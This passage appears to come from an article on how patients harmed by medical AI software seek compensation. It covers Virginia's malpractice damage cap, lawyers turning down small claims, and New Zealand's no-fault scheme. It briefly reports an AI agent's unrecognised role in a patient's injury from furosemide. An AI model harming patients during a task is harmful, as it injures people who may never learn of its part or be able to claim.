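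State law can reduce the award further. Virginia limits total malpractice damages, and ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, reports that the state's legislators rejected a bill to raise the limit significantly in the 2025–2026 session. Patients with smaller injuries may recover nothing, because few lawyers will take a case over a week in hospital if expert witnesses would cost more than the damages.

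Many losses never become claims. The woman who fainted after a stomach infection has a medical record that lists furosemide as the cause, not the software. New Zealand's scheme might pay her without anyone discovering the agent's role, but she would first have to know that she could claim.
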